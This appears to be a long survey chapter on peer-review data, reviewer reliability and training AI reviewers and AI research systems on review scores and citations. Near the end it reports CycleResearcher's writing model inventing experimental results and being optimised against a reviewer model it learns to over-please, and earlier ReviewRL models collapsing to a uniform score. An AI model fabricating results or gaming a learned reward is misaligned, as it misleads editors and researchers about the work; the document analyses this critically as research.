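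Scores from different years need a common scale. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, reports that ICLR used a scale of 1 to 10 in 2017–2019 and 2021, only 1, 3, 6 and 8 in 2020, and 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 from 2022 to 2025. In 2026 it used 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025). A 6 was therefore the second-highest score in 2020 but the third-highest two years later. One solution is to rank papers within each year. Even then, the 2026 scores aren't quite comparable with the others, because the reset after the identity leak means they date from before the authors replied, while the public scores from earlier years date from after the discussion.

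### Where the reviews come from

ICLR is the largest open source of peer reviews. Huang counts 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, and the 2026 and 2027 rounds have added about 200,000 more reviews. The papers up to 2025 include 17,426 that ICLR rejected and 7,474 that authors withdrew, so a model can learn from rejected and withdrawn papers as well as accepted ones. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but lets authors decide whether to release the reviews of rejected ones.

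PeerRead (2018), an early standard dataset, contains no author replies or meta-reviews. *NLPEER* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022) combined the openly licensed parts of PeerRead with new data from language-technology conferences and from F1000Research, a platform that publishes articles and then reviews them in public. F1000Research supplied 10,418 of the 11,515 reviews. *FMMD* (2026) also uses F1000Research, and links each review to the version of the article that the reviewer read, including its figures. Yang and colleagues describe another dataset, ORB, which covers high-energy physics.

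Reviewers and authors can also donate their reviews. The main example is ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews papers for several language-technology conferences. Its *Resources* page lists releases for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and a second version of NLPeer that adds reviews from eLife and PLOS.

| Set | Year | Source of the reviews | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerRead | 2018 | machine-learning and language-technology conferences | 14,700 papers, 10,700 reviews |
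| NLPeer | 2022 | language-technology conferences, F1000Research | 5,672 papers, 11,515 reviews |
| ORB | 2023 | high-energy physics | over 36,000 papers, over 89,000 reviews |
| ACL Rolling Review | 2024 release | donations | 1,063 reviews, 480 meta-reviews |
| *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* | 2025 | ICLR 2024 and 2025, with scores before and after the authors' replies | over 19,000 papers, over 74,000 reviews |
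| ProReviewer | 2026 | ICLR 2025 and 2026 | 5,011 papers |
| InternReviewer | 2026 | ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, up to 2025 | 184,857 pairs of a review and a reply |

The sizes can't simply be added up, because most of the recent sets draw on the same ICLR reviews.

### Who can give permission

ICLR reviews are public, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may train a model on them. The reviewer wrote the text, and it may describe the authors' unpublished results. In *Yes-Yes-Yes*, Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) therefore let only reviewers donate reviews and only authors donate drafts, and they ask the paper's authors before making a review public.

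The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even to anonymous reviews, because it covers information about any identifiable person. Editors know who the reviewers are, and others may be able to identify them from their expertise or writing style. Anyone who processes the reviews therefore needs consent or another legal ground.

The Yes-Yes-Yes scheme, which Dycke and colleagues set up at ACL Rolling Review, adds a review to the public dataset only after three approvals. First, the reviewer agrees to donate all their reviews from that round. Next, the editors accept the paper, so the reviews no longer reveal unpublished results. Finally, the authors agree to release the draft and its reviews. If they don't respond, neither is released.

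Reviewers and authors who donate data sign a licence as well as giving consent, because people can withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawals would force the organisers to keep changing a dataset that other researchers rely on. Open licences also usually require users to credit the author, which is impossible when the reviewer is anonymous, so donors transfer the copyright to ACL.

The scheme loses most of the reviews. Yang and colleagues asked 1,860 authors at four conferences whether they would release their review scores anonymously, and 59.9% agreed. If 60% of reviewers also agreed, which is only an assumption, and the conference accepted a quarter of its papers, the share of reviews that became public would be

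0.6 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 9%

The ACL Rolling Review part of NLPeer has 684 reviews of 476 papers, or about 1.4 per paper, and all the papers were accepted.

ACL Rolling Review changed its rules for donating review data in April 2024. Under its *Data Collection Protocol for ARR-DC*, authors decide at submission whether to donate, reviewers donate their scores as well as the text of their reviews, and rejected papers are eligible. Donated data about a rejected paper stays confidential for two years. Under the *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026), the data may now include, among other things, the versions of a review from before and after the authors' reply.

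Rejected papers first appeared in *ARR Data Collection Initiative 2025* (Lu, Dycke and colleagues, 2025). Its licence forbids commercial use and, according to its description, nobody should use the data to pre-train language models. *ARR Data Collection Initiative 2026* (2026) has the same restrictions. Neither mentions fine-tuning, so a university group could probably fine-tune a reviewing model on the data, but a company could not sell the result. If a donor later asks to withdraw, the organisers can remove the review from the dataset but not from a model already trained on it.

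### What venues and publishers allow

In 2022, Dycke and colleagues found that neither ICLR nor NeurIPS said whether reviewers had consented to this use of their reviews, or how others could use them. ICLR's reviews and author replies on OpenReview now carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial reuse with credit. The licence clarifies the copyright position but doesn't replace a legal ground under data-protection law. Kochetkov (2025) argues that rules in the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have significant gaps on training AI with copyrighted work and the outputs of open science.

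Conferences are stricter while a paper is under review. When ICML let its 2026 reviewers use language models, they could upload submissions only to tools that don't train on logged data. NeurIPS allows submitted code to be used only for the review. A developer who wants review records that include artifacts therefore has to ask the authors or wait until they publish their code.

Most journal reviews never become public, and the journal and its software supplier hold the only copies. Silverchair's *ScholarOne Customer Terms* (2025) allow the company to compile aggregate statistics and databases from its customers' content and use them commercially, as long as the compiled data doesn't identify anyone. The clause doesn't mention training a model on the text of reviews. The terms are an agreement with the journals that use ScholarOne, so a reviewer would have to check the journal's own terms.

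A conference can also ask for consent in advance. In NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment*, some reviewers work alone and others can consult a language model. Both the reviewers and the papers' authors must agree to take part, and the organisers log all exchanges between reviewers and the model.

### The case for wider use, and objections

Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025), in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, think researchers should use OpenReview's reviews and discussions much more. Many datasets for training language models come from crowd workers or other models and don't change after release. On OpenReview, experts disagree about real research, authors answer them, some people change their minds, and new topics appear every year. Sun and colleagues want to use these exchanges to build tools for reviewers, test models on open-ended tasks,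 and train models to weigh evidence as experts do. They also want the community to agree on guidelines for responsible use.

They worry that the reviews will get worse as the field grows, because newcomers learn to review by copying the reviews they see. In their model, if x is the share of bad reviews in one round, the expected share in the next is

x / ((1 + s)(1 − x) + x)

where s is how strongly people prefer to copy good reviews. If 20% of reviews are bad and s is 0.5, the share falls to 14% in the next round and 10% in the one after. If people slightly prefer bad reviews, with s at −0.25, it rises to 25%. Sun and colleagues call the model extremely simplified, and they don't estimate s from data, so it is an argument for training reviewers early and not a forecast.

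Reviewers have reasons to object to wider use of their reviews, including the risk of being named. During the 2025 leak, ICLR learned that a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions was circulating, and found someone posting comments that identified the reviewers of 600 papers. It had all known public copies of the dataset taken down within four days. Even without a leak, people can compare a large public collection of reviews with a suspected reviewer's other writing, a risk that Dycke and colleagues warn donors about. Reviewers who volunteered to help a conference may also not want to help a company build a product for free.

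### How much reviewers agree

A score reflects the reviewer and chance as well as the paper, and this label noise limits what a model can learn. Two NeurIPS experiments, in which separate committees judged the same papers, provide the best evidence of how large the noise is. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees in 2014 disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%) in 2021. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 882 papers include 118 that were withdrawn by their authors after they saw the reviews, and excluding these raises the observed disagreement rate to 26.6%.

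Some of these papers were borderline, but 24 of them had one committee unanimously in favour and the other unanimously against. The committees agreed least on which papers deserved honours. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. A developer who uses these honours to label the best papers is training the model on labels that are close to random.

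Researchers measure this kind of agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average of 0.34 for a single review, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.40. Averaging several reviews cancels out some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviews when a single review has reliability r:

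R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For four reviews, this is

4 × 0.34 / (1 + 3 × 0.34) = 1.36 / 2.02 = 0.67

Reaching 0.9 would take 18 reviews per paper. At four hours and $400 each, as in the earlier example, they would cost $7,200.

The starting figure of 0.34 may be too high for machine learning. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees' average first scores correlated at 0.575. Huang works out that papers usually had four reviews, and running the formula backwards gives a single review a reliability of about 0.25. With three reviews per paper, it would be 0.31. Bornmann and colleagues also found lower agreement in larger studies, and the average is 0.23 in a version of their analysis that gives those studies more weight.

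Other estimates are higher, but they compare reviewers who worked on the same committee. Cortes and Lawrence split the 2014 scores into a part that reviewers shared and a part particular to each reviewer, after correcting for reviewers who were generous or harsh with everyone. The two parts were about equal, which gives a single review a reliability of 0.5. The average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers should then correlate at 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee talk to each other and move their scores closer together. Huang uses final scores to estimate a reliability of 0.38 to 0.58 for single ICLR reviews, and warns that the method counts this convergence as agreement about quality.

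In preference learning, noise means that some pairs have the wrong winner. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.34 puts about 30% of randomly chosen pairs in the wrong order when each paper has one review. Averaging four reviews per paper reduces this to 19%. Dropping pairs with nearly equal scores would reduce errors further, but the training data would include fewer of the close decisions that editors find hardest.

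By contrast, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. It objects to Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each recommend revision for 90% of papers, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, the average that Bornmann and colleagues found. A low kappa therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers contradict each other, but a model learns very little from a recommendation that nearly every paper receives.

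Giving more weight to reviewers with certain traits, such as experience or expertise, probably wouldn't reduce noise in the training data much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) tested factors such as experience, expertise and similarity between reviewers on 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway, and found that most of the effects were small.

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still give incorrect labels. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting references, and so agree without judging quality. They also checked citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05), but among rejected papers, those with higher scores were cited more. Citations are a rough measure of influence, but this suggests that a model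 trained on review scores would learn more about recognising weak papers than about finding the best ones.

### Biases that averaging can't remove

More reviews per paper reduce random noise, but they don't correct a bias shared by the whole collection. Most of the review data comes from machine learning, where a paper typically reports experiments on standard benchmarks. A model trained on it may produce reviews of history or chemistry papers that request the wrong kind of evidence.

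Journal data contains few rejected papers, because journals such as Nature Communications publish reviews only for papers they accept. ACL Rolling Review acknowledges that its donated data is also skewed towards papers with more positive scores. Even with ICLR data, a developer can lose many weaker papers by leaving out withdrawn submissions, as *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* does. Huang found that authors withdrew 25.3% of the papers in the 2025 data.

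Final scores can also reflect pressure from authors. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end a long exchange. A model trained on such scores may learn that persistent authors have better papers. Training on the first scores instead avoids this, but it also loses the corrections reviewers made when authors showed them they had misread the paper.

Some reviews that enter the data as human judgements were written by AI. Huang cites an estimate that language models had substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, the first round affected. By 2026, a detector classified 21% of ICLR's reviews as entirely AI-written. A model trained on these reviews partly copies an older model, including its tendency to give higher scores.

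This contamination is hard to notice from the scores alone. AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms far more often than people do, so a larger share of AI-written reviews could raise agreement between reviewers, which a developer might mistake for cleaner data. Removing reviews that a detector flags helps, but the detector will miss some. Reviews from before ChatGPT are safe, but they don't cover the methods that current papers use.

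### Reviews of AI-generated papers

Very few public reviews concern papers known to be AI-generated. The largest collection is from Agents4Science, where 79 papers each received one human review. If AI did most of the work at every stage in the same share of these papers as of all submissions, about 45 of the reviews are of such papers. The other trials add only a handful of reviews. The organisers chose the 79 papers because AI reviewers had scored them highly. With only one human review per paper, nobody can measure how much experts would have disagreed.

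Forty-five reviews are enough for a small test of a reviewing model but far too few to train one. Collecting four reviews for each of 1,000 AI-generated papers would cost the $1.6 million estimated earlier, unless volunteers did the work. A model trained on reviews of human-written papers may also do badly on AI-generated ones. Human authors rarely report comparisons they never ran, so those reviews contain few examples of a reviewer catching this problem.

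ICLR 2027 may provide the first large set of reviews of AI-generated papers, because its authors have to disclose their use of AI. A developer could pick out the papers whose authors say that an agent did most of the research, and compare their reviews with those of the other papers. The labels would depend on authors telling the truth, and those who let an agent do everything have the most reason to hide it.

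## Training models to predict human judgements of research

Developers can use papers and their reviews to train a model to write reviews, predict scores, or predict which of two papers reviewers preferred. Several recent systems are first trained on one of these tasks, then trained with reinforcement learning to correct errors left by imitation training.

### Texts, scores and pairs

Models fine-tuned on review texts, such as OpenReviewer, learn to imitate reviewers. DeepReviewer's training examples, built from about 13,000 ICLR papers, also include long passages of reasoning, so the model learns to write an analysis before the review.

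Su and colleagues object that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to copy reviewers' style and doesn't stop it from inventing references. This is partly because training weights every word equally. Thousands of reviews call a paper well written, so a model can reduce its training loss a lot by learning such phrases, while the one sentence that identifies a broken proof hardly affects the loss.

To predict scores, the developer trains the model to output a number with as small a squared difference from the human score as possible. This favors guesses between the likely scores when the model is uncertain. Suppose a model considers a paper equally likely to get a 3 or an 8. A guess of 5.5 always gives a squared error of 6.25, while a guess of 3 or 8 gives either 0 or 25, an average of 12.5. A model that learns little about papers will therefore give nearly all of them scores in the middle of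 the scale.

Training on pairs avoids this problem, because the model has to choose. The standard formula, called Bradley-Terry, gives each paper a strength s:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

This is the same as the reward-model formula in the first section if s is e raised to the power of the score r. Suppose a model gives paper A a score of 0.2 and paper B a score of 0.9, but the reviewers preferred A. The strengths are 1.22 and 2.46, so the model gave A's win a probability of

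1.22 / (1.22 + 2.46) = 0.33

Training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by about 0.33, to 0.53 for A and 0.57 for B. The predicted probability that A wins rises from 0.33 to 0.49. In a real model, both scores come from the same adjustable numbers, so the step also changes the scores of similar papers. If reviewers choose the better of two papers only 70% of the time, training eventually puts the better paper's score 0.85 above the other's, which corresponds to a probability of 70%.

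### How ProReviewer works

Fang and colleagues trained ProReviewer, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to investigate a paper instead of reviewing it in one pass. At each step it reads a section, searches the paper for a phrase, or finishes. It also logs the paper's claims, along with its own questions and notes. For example, it might record a claim in the introduction that a method is "robust across domains", find later that the experiments cover only one domain, and mark the claim as weak. The final review must cite log entries for every strength and weakness it lists.

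Nobody has recorded step by step how human reviewers work through a paper, so Fang and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, as a teacher. They gave it papers from their set of 4,011 ICLR 2025 submissions, each with a detailed review by a confident human reviewer, and asked it to reconstruct an investigation that would lead to that review. This produced 31,312 example steps from 1,485 papers. Because the model had each review from the start, the examples show a plausible route to a known conclusion, which may not be the route the reviewer took.

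After fine-tuning on these steps, the model went through reinforcement learning. It generated eight attempts at each review, and training favoured those that scored better than the others. The first phase used only rewards calculated with simple rules, and the second added scores from another language model.

| Part of the reward | How it works | Weight in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | −1 for a step with an error, such as opening a section that doesn't exist | 1 |
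| Completeness | a quarter each for a summary, a strength, a weakness and a score | 1 |
| Match with human scores | 1 minus the difference from the human average, divided by 9 | 1 |
| Quality | the judge's average mark for technical depth and for pointing to specific parts of the paper | 2 |

Suppose a complete review with no invalid steps gives a 6 to a paper that human reviewers scored 5 on average, and the judge's mark is 0.6. The reward is 1 + 0.89 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.09. Matching the human score exactly would add 0.11, while raising the judge's mark to 0.7 would add 0.20. No part of the reward directly checks whether a criticism is true, so a false criticism that names a real table and discusses it in technical terms could still earn a high reward.

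### What the training achieved

Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer on 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers. Three other language models rated the reviews, and the overall score combined their ratings with how closely the reviews matched human scores. ProReviewer scored 0.57 out of 1. The best competing method, TreeReview, scored 0.55 using a 397-billion-parameter model.

Five experienced reviewers also compared pairs of reviews for 50 papers without knowing which system wrote them. They preferred ProReviewer to every competitor on usefulness of advice, technical depth and references to specific parts of the paper. TreeReview was slightly ahead on how well each review justified its claims. Fang and colleagues converted these choices into Bradley-Terry ratings on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. For references to specific parts of the paper, ProReviewer scored 1,272 and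 CycleReviewer, a fine-tuned model, scored 760, which implies a 95% chance that a person would prefer ProReviewer's review on this criterion.

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the model learning to format its reviews correctly. After fine-tuning alone, only 29.2% of its reviews were valid, and the invalid ones pulled its average down to 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised the share of valid reviews to 98.7%. It also raised the average among valid reviews from 0.43 to 0.58, a smaller but still substantial improvement.

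The method also worked without training. When Fang and colleagues gave the same instructions to the 397-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.60 overall, higher than the small trained model. Its reviews were better on average, but it matched human scores less closely (0.72 against 0.88).

The log makes ProReviewer's mistakes easier to find. Two experts checked 120 points from its reviews against the papers. The log supported nearly all of the points, but 12.8% of the log entries cited in them misrepresented the paper, often because the model had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table.

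### ReviewRL and InternReviewer

In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write reviews, and gave it related papers to read alongside the submission. They first rewarded it only for matching human scores, but the reviews became generic, because a model can predict a score without giving a useful reason for it. They then added a second reward for reviews that a judge model ranked above a reference review based on human ones.

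Zeng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed without fine-tuning first, because the model's scores converged on around 6. A large share of the papers had average human scores between 5 and 6, so a model could do fairly well by giving nearly every paper the same score. The researchers reduced the number of these papers in the training data and repeated those with very high or very low scores.

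InternReviewer, by Su and colleagues, searches the literature while it reviews a paper. Human review records don't include the reviewer's searches, so the model had no examples to imitate and its developers started with reinforcement learning. They rewarded similarity to a human review, the right format, a moderate number of searches and accurate citations. They avoided using a judge model because its verdict can change with the wording of its instructions. A program checks every reference against the search results, and the review loses a point if even one is missing from them.

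InternReviewer's score on this reference check rose from −0.82 before training to 0.86 after. Its reviews also became more similar to human reviews. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the similarity measure used as a reward, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on a second measure that was not part of the reward (0.95 against 0.90). One drawback of rewarding similarity is that it gives no credit for correct criticisms that the human reviewer missed.

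### Citations instead of reviews

Reviews are scarce outside machine learning, but citation counts are available in almost every field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train a set of models called Scientific Judge. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv through 2024. Each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, because older papers and papers in larger fields collect more citations. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. For example, a pair with 100 and 75 citations would not qualify, because the lead is only 25% of the higher count.

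The model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them and chooses one. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for choosing the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise. In the tests, Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and a model that always chose the paper shown first would score 0%.

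| Test for the 30-billion-parameter model | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers from bioRxiv | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. With 1,000 pairs, that is too close to 82.7% to say which is better. The result for 2025 is the strongest evidence that the model learned something lasting, because those papers came after its training data. The gains also persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher, so the model wasn't just recognising the work of famous groups. The biology result is weaker. It amounts to about nine extra correct answers, and physics papers made up 83% of the training pairs.

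The ICLR result is less impressive than it looks. Tong and colleagues removed the papers whose reviewers disagreed most or were least confident, then kept only the top and bottom 10% by score in each year. The scores in a typical pair differed by 6.1 points, about the gap between an 8 and a 2. Telling such papers apart helps find obviously weak submissions, but few of an area chair's difficult decisions involve papers with such different scores.

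### Citations and review scores as targets

A citation count combines the decisions of many researchers, while the review scores for an ICLR paper usually come from three or four people. Citations also exist for millions of papers and reflect what people did with the work. But they take years to build up, and papers on popular topics or useful tools tend to get more of them. Researchers may also cite a paper because they disagree with it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first.

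Review scores are available within months and come from people the conference asked to read the paper critically, but they are noisier for each paper.

Review scores and citations seem to agree at the extremes and differ in between. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation between review scores and later citations among accepted NeurIPS papers, but rejected papers with higher scores got more citations. Scientific Judge's success on the top and bottom tenths of ICLR submissions is consistent with this. A developer could use either target to filter out weak papers, but to choose the best accepted papers, they would first have to decide whether "best" means what reviewers admire or what other researchers will use.

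Neither target works well for checking correctness. Scientific Judge receives only the title and abstract, so it can't detect that an experiment failed or never took place. It couldn't distinguish an AI-generated paper with invented results and a persuasive abstract from an honest one.

### Preferences between research proposals

A model that guides research has to judge an idea before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability on AI safety research proposals. The benchmark, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, contains 92 pairs of proposals and the preferences of experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, so the benchmark is one of the few collections of expert judgements on AI-generated research plans.

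To help the experts agree, Baig and colleagues had four researchers rate a group of proposals separately, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. They measured agreement by comparing the preferences of a researcher in one pair with those in the other pair. Because the pairs had not talked to each other, any increase in agreement could not have come from researchers giving in to their discussion partners.

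Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, which is barely better than chance. After the discussions, they agreed on 68%, counting only preferences that a researcher felt strongly about. Some of the early disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

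The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and almost all the models scored within the range expected from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both are strong at other tasks. Fable 5 did better (69%) on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

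The test is too small to rank models, but it is good evidence that a model can have general ability without expert taste in research. The human figure of 77% applies only to clear cases. On ordinary pairs, the researchers started at 53%, so a model could hardly be expected to do much better.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later research as the standard instead of expert votes. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches people pursued. Experts who didn't know the source of each idea rated the AI proposals furthest below the papers on expected chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly poor ideas rather than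 missed opportunities.

### Learning one researcher's taste

If experts disagree, a developer can try to predict one person's choices instead of an average. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers to rate the same 2,000 research ideas and trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings. They also trained one on each of three language models' ratings, then tested every reward model on each researcher's preferences.

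| Whose ratings trained the model | Correct on researcher 1's pairs | Correct on researcher 2's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Training on a person's own ratings instead of the other person's added only two to five percentage points, but two people are too few to show how much taste varies between researchers. Using human ratings instead of a language model's made a much larger difference. Part of that difference may be because the reward models trained on AI ratings also read a literature review. Still, the results give developers reason to be cautious about replacing human judges with a language model to save money.

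In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms for only 15 comparisons each, which is far less work than rating 2,000 ideas. Their system starts from a general model of what the field prefers, then adjusts the weight of criteria such as novelty and adds rules for each researcher. It scored 0.693 on new comparisons, where 1 is perfect, and the general model alone scored 0.680. With ten test comparisons per person, the difference is about one answer out of 70.

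Simply showing a language model the 15 comparisons worked much worse (0.479), so the general model was useful. Some researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals, but 15 comparisons were too few to capture much of how they differed.

### How to test a review model

Test papers should be newer than the base language model, whose training data may include older papers and their reviews. Tong and colleagues tested on papers from September to December 2025, after the release of their base models, and accuracy stayed above 80%.

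The result should then be compared with how often human reviewers agree with each other. Under the previous section's assumptions, including a reliability of 0.34 for a single review, two reviewers would put a random pair of papers in the same order 61% of the time. A model that ranked papers by their true quality would agree with one reviewer 70% of the time, and with the average of four reviewers 81% of the time. A much higher result on ordinary papers would suggest that the test was too easy or that the model had access to the answers.

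A model can also agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other without having better judgement. It learns what a typical reviewer thinks, and each reviewer is usually closer to the typical one than to another individual. Agreement of 65%, for example, would be above the 61% rate between human reviewers but below what perfect knowledge of quality would give.

A venue that plans to use the model on AI-generated papers should test it on such papers. In the trial of three coding agents described earlier, an AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts missed most of their flaws. The developer can compare the model's scores with an expert audit of the same papers' code and data. The developer could also run a small test using the human reviews from Agents4Science.

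Developers can test whether a model notices faults by giving it papers with planted errors. Fang and colleagues used 115 papers from a dataset in which Dycke and Gurevych had planted errors, for instance by changing a result so that it contradicted the conclusion. A second language model judged whether each review had identified the error, and when it judged that a review had, people agreed 88% of the time. Developers should also run the model on the unaltered papers, because a model that reports faults everywhere will catch many errors.

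### Why matching reviewers is different from being right

Fang and colleagues used four methods to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, then measured how well each trained version matched human scores and how many planted errors it found.

| Method | Match with human scores (1 is perfect) | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReviewer | 0.85 | 5% |
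| ReviewRL, rebuilt by Fang and colleagues | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 0.88 | 27% |

The four differ little in how well they match human scores, but ProReviewer found more than ten times as many errors as CycleReviewer. One reason is that it is easy to do well on matching human scores, since an average error of one point still gives 0.89. The test papers averaged 5.3, so if a typical paper's score was one point away from that, a program that gave every paper 5.3 would also get 0.89.

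Even ProReviewer missed nearly three-quarters of the errors. Fang and colleagues examined some of the missed cases, and in 44% of those involving an altered conclusion, the log contained the inconsistency but the final review prioritised other weaknesses and left it out.

A better match with human scores would not fix this, because reviewers miss errors too, and their scores then teach the model that a faulty paper is good. The AI Scientist's workshop paper had an average of 6.33 from its reviewers, although more than half of its test data also appeared in its training data. Under ProReviewer's formula, a model that overlooked the problem and gave the paper 6.33 would earn the full point for matching. If it found the overlap and gave the paper a 3, it would earn

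1 − (6.33 − 3) / 9 = 0.63

A developer can reduce this penalty by correcting the scores of papers with known faults before training, or by adding a reward for finding planted errors. Both require labels that don't depend on what the original reviewers noticed, and for experimental papers that means paying someone to check the code and data.

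## Rewarding AI researchers with predicted reviewer approval

A model that predicts reviewers' scores can help an editor sort submissions. Developers can also use its predictions to train an AI system that writes papers or proposes ideas. If the predictor misses a fault, this training won't teach the system to avoid it.

### How the loop works

The loop is a form of reinforcement learning. A language model writes a batch of papers or ideas, a reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce work like the high-scoring ones before it writes the next batch. No one has to read anything during the loop, so developers can run it on thousands of papers without paying for reviews.

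An early example is *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained a writing model on about 12,700 accepted machine-learning papers and a reviewing model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of about 4,200 submissions to ICLR 2024. The writing model then received the reference lists of recent papers and wrote three new papers from each list. For example, if CycleReviewer scored the three at 4.9, 5.2 and 5.8, training made the writing model more likely to produce the third and less likely to produce the first. The researchers repeated this over several rounds.

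Weng and colleagues say openly that the AI writer invented its results to save time. Nobody ran any experiments, so the reward couldn't depend on whether a method worked.

| Papers | Average score from CycleReviewer | Average score from people |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, one attempt | 5.36 | not measured |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 attempts | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Preprints by human authors | 5.24 | not measured |
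| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | not measured |
| All submissions to ICLR 2024 | not measured | 5.5 |
| Accepted papers at ICLR 2024 | not measured | 6.4 |

The score of 5.36 in the first row is above the preprints and not far below the accepted papers, but it comes from CycleReviewer, which also supplied the reward used to train the writing model. Without reinforcement learning, the model scored 5.12. CycleReviewer's scores differ from human averages by about 0.9 points on a typical paper. Averaging over many papers won't remove this error if the writing model has learned to produce something that CycleReviewer consistently scores too highly.

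In the second row, where the researchers kept only the best of 100 attempts, CycleReviewer scored the papers well above accepted human work. Three experts who each read ten of these papers gave them an average of 4.8, which is 2.2 points below CycleReviewer's score and also below the average ICLR submission. Different reviewers scored the ICLR papers, so the human scores are only roughly comparable, but the difference in reviewers is unlikely to explain that gap. The experts gave papers from a 2024 version of The AI Scientist a lower average, 3.6. They didn't score unselected papers, so it is unclear whether choosing the best of 100 improved the papers at all.

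### Screening ideas before running code

A safer use of predicted approval is to decide which ideas are worth testing. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng et al., 2025) trained a reward model on 24,445 ICLR records from 2017 to 2024 to predict a paper's average review score from its abstract. The model was 72% accurate at predicting whether each of 100 ICLR 2025 papers scored above 5.5, compared with 65% for human annotators. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance.

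The AlphaResearch agent works on mathematical problems whose solutions a program can score, such as packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. A language model proposes an idea, and the agent drops it if the reward model predicts a score of 5.5 or less. Otherwise the language model writes code for the idea, and the agent runs the code and uses the result in later proposals. The agent beat the best human results on two of eight problems, both about packing circles, by small margins (for 26 circles, a sum of 2.636 against 2.634).

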